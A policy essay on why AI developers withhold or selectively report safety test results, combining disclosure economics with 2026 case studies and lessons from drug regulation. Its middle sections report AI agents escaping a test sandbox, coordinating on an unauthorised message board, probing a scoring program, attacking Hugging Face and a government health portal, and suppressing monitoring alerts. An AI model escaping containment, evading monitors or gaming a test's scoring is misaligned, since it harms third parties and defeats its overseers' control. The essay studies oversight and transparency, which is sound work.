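Unravelling stops at one third because untested models keep the average safety of silent models from falling further. Customers judge silent models correctly on average, since those models do have an average safety of one third. But they underestimate the untested models, which average 0.5, and overestimate the ones whose developers are hiding a result, which average only 0.17.

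Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that the threshold rises with the chance that the company has no information. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities.

| Chance that a developer has tested | It hides scores below | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |
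| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Silence about a routine test therefore strongly suggests a bad result, because nearly every developer will have run the test, but silence about an unusual test is much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, where the model escaped only in extended runs, a committee had little reason to suspect that the company had tried extended runs.

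Dye's explanation relies partly on chance deciding which companies have information. In Escudé (2026), *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, the sender instead learns in secret and has a limited ability to misreport what she finds. The receiver is as sceptical as possible and ends up learning everything the sender discovered. So secrecy about testing doesn't always protect a company, at least if its listeners are as sceptical as the receiver in the theory.

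### When disclosure is costly

A company may also stay silent because publishing has a cost, which Robert Verrecchia added to the theory in 1983. Suppose everyone knows that every developer has tested, but publishing a score costs a developer as much as losing 0.1 points of its customers' trust. A developer with score T is indifferent between publishing and staying silent if its score minus the cost, T − 0.1, equals the average score of the silent developers, T/2. That gives T = 0.2, so the worst fifth stay silent. More generally, the threshold is twice the cost, and if the cost is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

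Silence still reveals a lot here, but only to customers who know the cost of disclosure and can therefore work out that every silent developer scored below 0.2. A real developer that says it can't share a result for security reasons may be telling the truth, and outsiders who can't judge the size of that risk will struggle to infer anything about the result.

There is some evidence that these costs matter in practice. Kao (2022) found that drug companies in more competitive markets were less likely to publish their clinical trial results, apparently because disclosure could help rivals or endanger their patents. Frontier AI is also very competitive, so developers may withhold results for similar reasons, including some that have nothing to do with safety.

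Silence is harder to interpret with AI because the same result can be good news for one audience and bad news for another. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news might prompt someone else to act in a way that hurts the company. In some equilibria, the company discloses only moderate results. Similarly, a very high score on a hacking test could attract both customers and regulators, so a developer might prefer to keep quiet about both its weakest and its strongest models. A listener who hears nothing wouldn't know whether to suspect a very weak model or a very strong one.

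These theories can also be too cynical. Smith points out that managers often disclose bad news, and that one attempt to fit voluntary disclosure models to real forecasts couldn't explain how often they do. Most of the models assume that managers care only about today's share price. Real managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later. An AI developer that expects its employees to talk to journalists has a similar reason to disclose bad news before they do.

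### Are listeners suspicious enough?

Even if everybody knows that a company has tested, unravelling only works if listeners draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and could reveal or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act on what she had or hadn't heard. The researchers also asked both players what they believed, to see whether bad decisions came from bad guesses about the other player.

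Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the game didn't fully unravel. Many receivers held overly generous beliefs about senders who stayed silent, unless they got repeated feedback. Receivers' actions were strongly related to their stated beliefs, so they weren't simply careless. On average, senders accurately predicted what receivers would do, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those predictions.

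A few naive customers can make it worthwhile for a company to hide a bad score, even when the other customers are sceptical. Suppose every developer has tested, everyone knows it, and publishing is free. Developers scoring below a threshold T stay silent. Half the customers are naive and assume a silent model has an average score of 0.5. The other half correctly work out that silent developers score T/2 on average. A silent developer therefore gets an average trust of 0.25 + T/4, which equals T when T is one third. Developers scoring below one third can thus keep their scores hidden, even though nobody doubts that they tested. If only a quarter of customers were naive, the threshold would fall to one fifth.

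Legislators may never find out what a developer withheld, so they may not get the feedback they need. But committee staff have more time and experience than most laboratory participants, and they can ask why a developer hasn't published something.

What listeners want to believe may matter too. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet had people play disclosure games about facts that were either neutral or relevant to their self-image. Receivers were less sceptical when the sceptical conclusion would have threatened their self-image. An official who has publicly championed a model might be similarly reluctant to think the worst of it, although the experiment didn't test officials.

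According to a VoxEU column on disclosure, policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A committee could do this for itself by keeping a list of questions a developer hasn't answered, since members are more likely to interpret a silence if somebody points it out.

### Showing only the cleanest test

A developer can also publish one good result and keep quiet about several bad ones. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of trials, and one test consists of ten independent trials. The chance that the model never misbehaves in a single test is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the developer runs five such tests, the chance that the model misbehaves at least once in every test is (1 − 0.107)⁵, or about 57%. The developer therefore has a 43% chance of getting at least one test without misbehavior, which it can publish.

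The developer could then accurately say that its model behaved well in all ten trials. If it had reported all fifty, the model would almost certainly have looked bad. It would misbehave in ten of them on average, and the chance of it behaving well in all fifty is about 1 in 70,000.

Seeing only the cleanest of five tests makes it harder for a listener to tell this model from a much safer one that misbehaves in 1% of trials. The safer model passes a single test about 90% of the time, so one clean test is 8.4 times as likely from the safer model as from this one. A listener who began by thinking the two equally likely should then be 89% confident that she is looking at the safer model. But if she knows that she is seeing the cleanest of five tests, she should be only 70% confident, because the safer model almost always produces at least one clean test in five and this one does so 43% of the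 time.

Nobody has to fake a result for this to happen. An engineer might rerun a test after each small change to the settings and keep the result that looks most reliable. Or five teams might test similar versions of a model, and the communications team might choose the clearest example. The arithmetic is the same as long as good results are more likely than bad ones to reach the audience.

Drug trials provide evidence that this kind of selection is a real problem. In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani studied results from trials conducted before a drug's approval. Among the trials that researchers had not preregistered, or publicly recorded before they began, the number of results jumped sharply at the threshold for a positive finding. Chance alone would not normally produce such a jump, so it suggests that some researchers adjusted their results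 or withheld disappointing ones.

### What a list of tests would change

Suppose a rule required developers to say which tests they had run but let them keep the results confidential. A listener who saw five tests on the list and one clean result in the briefing would know to ask about the other four. If the developer refused to answer, she could reasonably suspect that those tests had gone badly. In the containment example, a listener who saw an entry for "50 extended runs" would notice that the briefing mentioned only the 200 standard ones.

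Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, supports this. He studied investors who might find out whether a company has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the fewer results the company withholds. A list of tests would make finding out much more likely, even without scores.

The list works best if the developer is free to publish its good results. When a government classifies all the results of a test, good and bad, outsiders can't learn anything from the developer's silence. Officials with clearance can still learn from it if they know what is on the list.

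*Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) models a company that can pay for a trial of a drug already on sale. The trial may show that the drug is as good as its competitor, show that it is worse, or be inconclusive. The company can hide a bad result but can't forge a good one. The paper compares a registry, which records that a trial exists, with a results database, which records what the trial found.

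Some invented figures show how their model works. Suppose doctors are initially 50% confident that the drug is as good as its competitor, and a trial has an 80% chance of settling the question. The company earns $1 million for every percentage point of doctors' confidence. The table shows the most it would pay for a trial if doctors are sophisticated and expect a trial when they can't see whether one took place.

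| Rule | Doctors' confidence if the company runs no trial | Doctors' confidence if it runs a trial and shows no result | Most it would pay for a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 17% | 17% | $33 million |
| Compulsory registry | 50% | 17% | $0 |
| Compulsory registry and voluntary database | 50% | 0% | $0 |
| Voluntary database only | 0% | 0% | $50 million |

Without rules, a company that runs no trial looks as though it is hiding one, so it has a strong reason to run a trial and hope for a good result. A compulsory registry removes that pressure because the company can prove that it didn't test. It then earns $50 million without running a trial. A trial could raise or lower that amount, but the average would still be $50 million before the cost of the trial, so no trial is worth paying for.

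The zeros depend on the assumption that each extra point of confidence is worth the same amount. Dahm and colleagues think that drug companies' profits rise faster as confidence grows, because in one study the most successful tenth of new drugs accounted for 52% of the value of all new drugs. In that case, a registry would deter some trials but not all.

A registry alone also leaves the company with an excuse for not reporting a result, because doctors know that it ran a trial but the trial may have been inconclusive. When the company can post inconclusive results in a database, doctors assume that a missing result is a bad one, so they learn the outcome of every trial. An AI developer has similar excuses, such as a misconfigured network. A list of tests would therefore be more useful if the developer could also record on it that a test had failed for technical reasons, with enough detail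 for somebody to check.

Dahm and colleagues found that voluntary registries have no effect, because a company that wants to hide a bad result can choose not to register the trial. This is a reason to doubt AI developers' voluntary promises to list their tests, though a developer that values its reputation might still keep its promise.

If doctors are perfectly sophisticated, Dahm and colleagues prefer a voluntary database without a registry, because such doctors assume the worst of any company that posts nothing. The choice is harder with less sophisticated doctors, because a compulsory registry and a database give society more accurate information about each trial but lead to fewer trials than having no rules. Dahm and colleagues give qualified support to the registry and database in this case. The experiments on scepticism suggest that legislators and the public may be closer to the less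 sophisticated doctors, which strengthens the case for a compulsory list.

Evidence from a change in the rules is more encouraging than the theory. Menghan Wang, of the University of Hong Kong, studied what happened when the US extended its requirement to report trial results from approved products to unapproved ones. The number of new trials rose significantly, starting a year after the change, and companies seem to have learned from each other's failures. But the increase came from trials of existing drugs rather than new ones. US companies also already had to register their trials, so the study doesn't show what would happen if AI developers had to start listing tests that outsiders don't know about.

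AI developers also need to test to know whether a product works, and the state laws and the EU's Code already expect them to assess severe risks. A duty to list tests is therefore unlikely to stop testing altogether. It could still discourage the optional tests that are most likely to find something alarming, such as giving a model more time and tools to escape. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring some of those tests, so that a developer couldn't keep alarming results off its list by skipping them.

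## What does the record of AI companies show?

AI companies have disclosed many embarrassing facts about their own models, but often weeks after the event and sometimes only because an outsider noticed first. California is suing OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about how safely it tests its models. OpenAI says it has been transparent, and no court has ruled. Researchers comparing companies' safety documents have found large gaps, but nobody seems to have measured how often a company's briefings mislead.

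### How the Hugging Face attack came out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a test environment that should have had no connection to the internet. Agents running on the models escaped the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) is OpenAI's account of the incident.

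| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident |
| 24 July | Reuters reports, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not notice for a week |
| 4 August | State attorneys general write to OpenAI |
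| August | Members of Congress write to OpenAI, and later to both OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports |
| September | California opens a formal investigation and serves a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues |

OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If Hugging Face had monitored its servers less carefully, the public might have heard about the attack much later, or never.

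The public also learned the scale of the attack slowly. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) still referred to a single escaped "agent" in its letter of 4 August. Three weeks later, METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

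It isn't clear when OpenAI knew how many agents were involved. The full reports came five weeks after the announcement, but reading 70,000 messages takes time, so the delay doesn't prove that the company was hiding something. Still, officials had to decide what to ask OpenAI before they knew that hundreds of agents had worked together.

OpenAI deserves some credit for the August reports. California's reporting duty may not have covered the attack, because nobody was hurt, and a report to the state would have been confidential. OpenAI instead published a technical account and let outsiders examine what its agents had written to each other. According to The Vanguard, the company says it commissioned an independent report and notified the organisations affected.

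### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The first bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains. The complaint's caption doesn't cite SB 53, and neither claim is for the fines in that act. Bonta could in principle still use a breach of SB 53 to support his case, because the unfair competition law covers practices that break other laws.

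SB 53 would have suited Bonta's case poorly. Its main ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk, and nobody has suggested that the attack on Hugging Face came close to causing 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Its penalty clause also provides only for fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is seeking small fines of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. He would have to prove 200 violations each against OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group to collect as much as one maximum fine under SB 53.

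Bonta's most important claim for disclosure is that OpenAI falsely reassured the public. He alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while it removed safeguards from experimental models and tested them in a sandbox they could escape. In the weeks before the attack, he says, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

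If employees saw the signs and OpenAI kept promising constant oversight, it knowingly misled people, but if nobody saw them, the people who wrote the assurances may have believed them. Bonta doesn't have to decide yet which happened, because a statement can generally violate California's unfair competition law if it is likely to deceive the public, whether or not the company meant it to.

The exact wording of OpenAI's assurances will also matter. A company can truthfully say that it monitors its agents even if it does so badly, but a claim that somebody watches every test is false if a single test goes unwatched.

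Much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. He cites its report in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These candid disclosures are now helping the state to sue, so some companies' lawyers may advise their clients to publish less. A court could reduce that effect by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a lighter penalty.

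### Eighty losses of control

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Officials have changed what the number refers to as they have repeated it. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a public statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office described it as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard.

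IBTimes UK points out that the "80 cyber incidents" Bonta mentioned are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, such as an agent using a website without permission but doing no damage there. Someone who hears only Bonta's phrase could easily imagine 80 attacks on other companies. The complaint is worded more carefully, and The Vanguard reports that his office also said in its statement that OpenAI had lost control of its agents "during testing". But the short phrase is easier to repeat, so an attorney general's messaging can simplify a finding in the same way as a company's.

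The count is also hard to interpret without the number of tests OpenAI ran. Eighty losses of control in 1,000 tests would be a rate of 8%, while 80 in a million would be 0.008%. OpenAI hasn't published enough to calculate the rate, and it may define "loss of control" differently from other developers.

### Briefings without documents

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

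California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI provided little beyond publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also complained that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer has identified.

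Both accounts of the investigation could be accurate, because a company can hold many briefings and hand over few documents. It chooses what to describe in a briefing, whereas the logs might contain things its executives don't know or would rather not discuss. OpenAI could also argue that it needed more time, since California sued only about seven weeks after the September subpoena. But a lack of time would better explain an incomplete answer than the outright refusal the state alleges.

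Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, or that OpenAI learned of it late. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, whether its assurances were misleading and whether it obstructed the investigation. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the stage when each side must give the other relevant documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. But Myrow warns that the parties may settle first, and much of the evidence could then stay private.

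### The Australian health portal

California disputes Pusateri's claim about severity, citing an earlier case. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the break-in in August and told Australia on 10 September. A hearing on 6 October dealt with the case.

Australia therefore heard about the intrusion between 72 and 101 days after it happened, depending on which day in June it occurred. OpenAI itself didn't know about it for at least the first month, and after discovering it took between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia.

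No reporting deadline would have shortened the month or more in which nobody knew. The deadlines in California, New York, Illinois and the EU also apply to reports to authorities, not to a developer's warning to the organisation its model broke into. That organisation may need to check for damage and close the security gap.

The case also affects how to read OpenAI's July announcement, in which the company called the Hugging Face attack "unprecedented". One of its agents had already entered another organisation's system the month before. "Unprecedented" may still be fair, since hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for more than two days. And if OpenAI discovered the Australian case only in August, it couldn't have mentioned it in July. But anyone who concluded from the announcement that nothing similar had happened before would have been wrong.

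Descriptions of the Australian case differ in how alarming they sound. Myrow calls the target a "health statistics portal", which suggests aggregate figures. The complaint mentions attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, and this portal is probably one of them. IBTimes UK reports that the models accessed non-public data. These descriptions don't establish whether the agent reached very sensitive records or only unpublished statistics.

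### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI is right that the problem isn't unique to it. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack nine days earlier, and that announcement may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

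In April Anthropic also gave House staff a classified briefing on its new model, and in May it showed members of Congress a model breaking into a mock bank. By then, one of its models had apparently broken into a real organisation, but it isn't publicly known whether Anthropic was aware of this at the time. If it was and said nothing, it left out something members would clearly have wanted to hear. If it wasn't, the briefings were honest but incomplete, and a rule against misleading statements would not have improved them.

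### A disputed promise in a safety framework

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Less than six weeks after the act took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this rule. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group claimed that OpenAI had released the model without special safeguards that its framework requires at that level of risk.

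OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do. It acknowledged that the framework was ambiguous, but said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card and was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

OpenAI and the Midas Project mostly agree about what OpenAI did but disagree about what it had promised. If the Midas Project's reading of the framework is right, OpenAI may have broken the law, and its claim to have complied may have been misleading. If OpenAI's reading is right, the company kept its promise, but many readers would have expected more protection than they got. A framework is much less useful to the public if the developer can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases a model. SB 53 requires developers to publicly justify material changes to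 a framework, but a company can argue that a clarification isn't a change.

The Midas Project has its own dispute with OpenAI, which subpoenaed the group in 2025 for its communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to overwhelm the group with paperwork. OpenAI said its subpoenas to critics were part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk and were meant to uncover conflicts of interest. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relies on public documents, so readers can judge it on its merits regardless of this dispute.

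### Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally on ten counts, including deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land (2026). It seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence, and that OpenAI ignored repeated warnings from experts and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

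The complaint refers to two shootings whose alleged perpetrators reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them. OpenAI told Action News Jax that its models had repeatedly encouraged both people to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated with the police. Even if this is true, it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's general assurances were misleading, because a chatbot may repeatedly encourage someone to seek support and still answer a question it should have refused.

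In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements, but makes all its other allegations on "information and belief". Lawyers use that phrase for things they have reason to think are true but can't yet prove. California makes all its allegations on the same basis. It is often hard to prove that a company misled the public, because the evidence of what it knew is usually in its own files.

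### Earlier denials and omissions

Some older cases are easier to judge because the company admitted the facts or the evidence became public. In *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported a former OpenAI employee's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used the model. After the article appeared, Microsoft acknowledged that the tests had used it and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. The denial was false, but the spokesman may have repeated what colleagues told him.

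OpenAI's handling of a theft in 2023 was closer to a pure omission. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, according to Cade Metz's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024). They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer information and had no known links to a foreign government. Those are sensible reasons not to panic, but the theft was relevant whoever the hacker was, because Congress was starting to ask how well AI companies protect their technology.

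*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, before releasing the model in 2025. Companies could keep disappointing scores private, so Meta could show only its best result. It then advertised the high score of an experimental version that differed from the model it released. Meta labelled this version experimental, but many readers would have assumed that they could download it.

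### How companies' safety documents score

Individual scandals may be unusual, so it's useful to compare many companies on the same questions. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria borrowed from risk management in industries where failures can be deadly. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

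The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all of them would have scored 52%, so developers could improve a lot by copying each other. Most companies didn't state in numbers how much risk they would accept, which leaves them free to decide that a risk is acceptable after they see the test results.

These scores measure only what a company has written, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly, and a reckless one with a well-written framework could score well. The researchers also chose the criteria, and someone who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for software might choose others. Still, a low score means that outsiders have few definite commitments to hold the company to.

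The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of information, including training data, computing power and how people use a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40 out of 100, compared with 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much more secretive companies became. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, including xAI, which pulled down the average. The wide range of scores is more informative. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM doesn't compete to build the most capable models, so it discloses less that a rival would want.

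Neither study examines whether a company's test results justify its conclusions. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent critic of AI companies, did so in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), which reviewed how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported tests for dangerous abilities. The companies often reported that their models did well on these tests, particularly in biology and hacking, and then concluded that the models weren't too dangerous without explaining why. He also thought that the companies weren't getting the best performance from their models in testing, and that they published too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

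The missing explanation is a serious gap. Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its model outscored most biologists on a test about viruses, and concludes that the model provides little help with weapons. Both statements could be true if the hard part of making a weapon is the laboratory work, which the test doesn't cover. But nobody can check that argument unless the developer gives it. Stein-Perlman's review is one person's judgement, without a scoring system that others could repeat, and it predates the models and state laws of 2026. It would be worth repeating with several independent reviewers.

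### Do warnings of danger serve the companies?

Critics have also accused AI companies of exaggerating danger to attract customers, investors and favourable laws. In October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would hurt its smaller rivals. A month later Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model in a cyber campaign. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence.

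Some alarming claims by AI companies didn't hold up. In February 2019 OpenAI refused to release the full version of its language model GPT-2, because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. When Anthropic first announced the 2025 cyber campaign, it claimed that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate that could be a thousand times lower.

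Neither example shows that the company was insincere. OpenAI didn't know in February 2019 what people would do with GPT-2, and a precaution can be sensible even if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic corrected its mistake quickly and in public. But if companies made only random mistakes, they would understate danger about as often as they exaggerated it. A useful study would collect their corrections and count how many fixed exaggerations and how many fixed understatements.

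California makes a different version of the accusation. Bonta argues that OpenAI's "self-serving statements" about the attack on Hugging Face encouraged fantasies about rogue machines, and that the real cause was the company's decision to test dangerous models without proper oversight. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and said that its agents took actions "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. People chose the sandbox, the models and the safeguards, even though no one told the agents to attack. An account that focuses on the agents' behaviour makes the technology sound powerful and takes attention away from the people who set up the test.

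The strongest evidence against the accusation is that warnings can harm the company that issues them, and a company that wanted only publicity could have found a less harmful way to get it. Bonta cites the warnings OpenAI has given about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade as evidence that the company should have foreseen this one. The disclosures of 2026 also led to letters from Congress, demands from 15 other states that OpenAI preserve its records, and a lawsuit.

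The theory that AI companies support regulation to hurt smaller rivals fits some policies badly. Anthropic, for example, supported SB 53, which places most of its duties on large developers, including Anthropic. The theory is more plausible for rules that apply to every developer, since a large company can afford lawyers more easily than a start-up can.

A listener can learn more from what a company gives up than from how worried its executives sound. A company loses revenue when it delays a model, but it can write an essay about catastrophe at almost no expense. Even a delay isn't conclusive, because the model might have been late anyway.

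Axios' *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reports that some people in Washington would apparently prefer executives to say less. Saying less could calm a debate in which executives compete to sound alarming. But if executives learn that officials dislike warnings and that states sue over reassurances, they may stop volunteering either. Officials would then depend even more on formal reports, which currently omit many of the incidents that came to light in 2026.

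### What these cases can't show

All of these cases became known because a victim noticed, an employee talked, the company admitted it, or an outsider investigated. They prove that the problems happen, but not how often. Accurate briefings rarely make the news, so a list of scandals makes companies look less honest than they are, but the list also omits successful deceptions, which has the opposite effect.

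Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Suppose one developer's agents escape 100 times a year and its monitoring catches 80 of the escapes, while another's escape 400 times and its monitoring catches only 20. If both publish everything they know, the developer with better monitoring reports four times as many escapes as the other, although it had a quarter as many. OpenAI's 80 losses of control could therefore mean that its agents behave unusually badly, that it has searched its records unusually thoroughly, or both.

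To estimate how often briefings are misleading, an auditor would need to choose statements at random from everything a company told officials over a year and compare each one with the logs and emails behind it. If she checked even 50 statements and found none misleading, she could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the company's statements were misleading. She would need the company's permission or a law that gave her access. Some statements would also be hard to recover because nobody wrote them down.

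## What have other industries learned from misleading briefings?

Outsiders rarely see the records behind AI companies' briefings, but they have seen such records in some older industries. Drug companies' press releases left out most of the US government's reasons for rejecting their products. Two Boeing pilots let a regulator keep believing information they knew was out of date, and ExxonMobil's chief executive dismissed climate models while his company's scientists were forecasting warming quite accurately. US regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear power now have rules that do more than ban lies. These regulators can also refuse a company permission to sell or operate, which no US AI regulator can do.

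### Drug companies and their rejection letters

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems with the application. For many years the FDA kept these letters confidential, so the public generally knew only what the company chose to announce. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie et al., 2015) compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. Lurie worked at the FDA, which gave the researchers access to both.

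The companies issued no press release about 11 of the 61 letters (18%), and for another 13 they issued a release that matched none of the statements in the letter. The public therefore learned none of the FDA's reasons in 24 cases (39%). Altogether, the letters contained 687 statements about problems, and the press releases repeated 93 of them (14%).

The researchers counted matches generously, since a release only had to cover the same issue as the letter, even if it gave less detail (Pink Sheet, 2015). But an average letter contained about 11 statements, and nobody would expect a short press release to repeat them all. The most serious problems are more informative. The FDA called for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, and 19 of the companies mentioned this. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned that. Some of those differences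 in death rates may have been due to chance, but a reader judging the drug's safety would still want to know about them.

Lurie and colleagues examined every first rejection letter from one FDA centre over almost five years, rather than selecting scandals, so their study gives a rate. Nobody has a comparable rate for AI briefings.

The Rheumatologist reported that publicly traded companies were more likely to announce an FDA rejection, and that their releases repeated more of the agency's points. This may be because securities law gives investors a remedy against half-truths. But the sample was small, and the researchers found few other clear differences between companies that disclosed a lot and those that disclosed little.

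Companies disclosed much less about refuse-to-file letters, in which the FDA refuses even to review an application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters, and 35 of the 644 reasons in them. One likely explanation is that investors often know when the FDA is due to decide on a drug, so they notice if the company says nothing that day. Fewer people know when a company has submitted an application, so it is easier to keep quiet about a refusal.

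The FDA has since begun to publish its rejection letters. In July 2025 it released more than 200, but they concerned drugs it had later approved, and most were already public (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*). The more important change came on 4 September, when the FDA released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) noted that the public had never before had access to letters about drugs the FDA hadn't approved. One lawyer told RAPS, an association for medical regulation professionals, that prompt publication may break the FDA's own disclosure rules.

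An earlier FDA task force argued for publishing rejection letters partly because companies may give an incomplete account of a rejection, according to Ropes & Gray (2025). Publication lets a journalist check a company's press release against the letter the same day, though it doesn't force the company to write a better release. Researchers could now repeat Lurie's comparison on newer rejections to find out whether companies have become more candid.

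### Fair balance in drug advertising

The FDA's advertising rules also regulate how prominently a company presents a drug's benefits and risks. An advertisement for a prescription drug must strike a "fair balance" between information about the drug's effectiveness and information about its side effects and contraindications (reasons some patients shouldn't take it). An advertisement can therefore break the rule even if every sentence in it is true.

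*Fair Balance and Adequate Provision in Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Online Banner Advertisements* describes how the FDA has applied its fair balance requirement to online banners. In 2008 it wrote to Novartis about eight banners that promoted the benefits of the drug Diovan and left out all the risks. A year later it objected to five GlaxoSmithKline banners for Treximet. These included the risks, but in a small strip of text that scrolled past automatically, while the benefits took up most of the space. The FDA complained that nothing alerted readers to the importance of the risk information.

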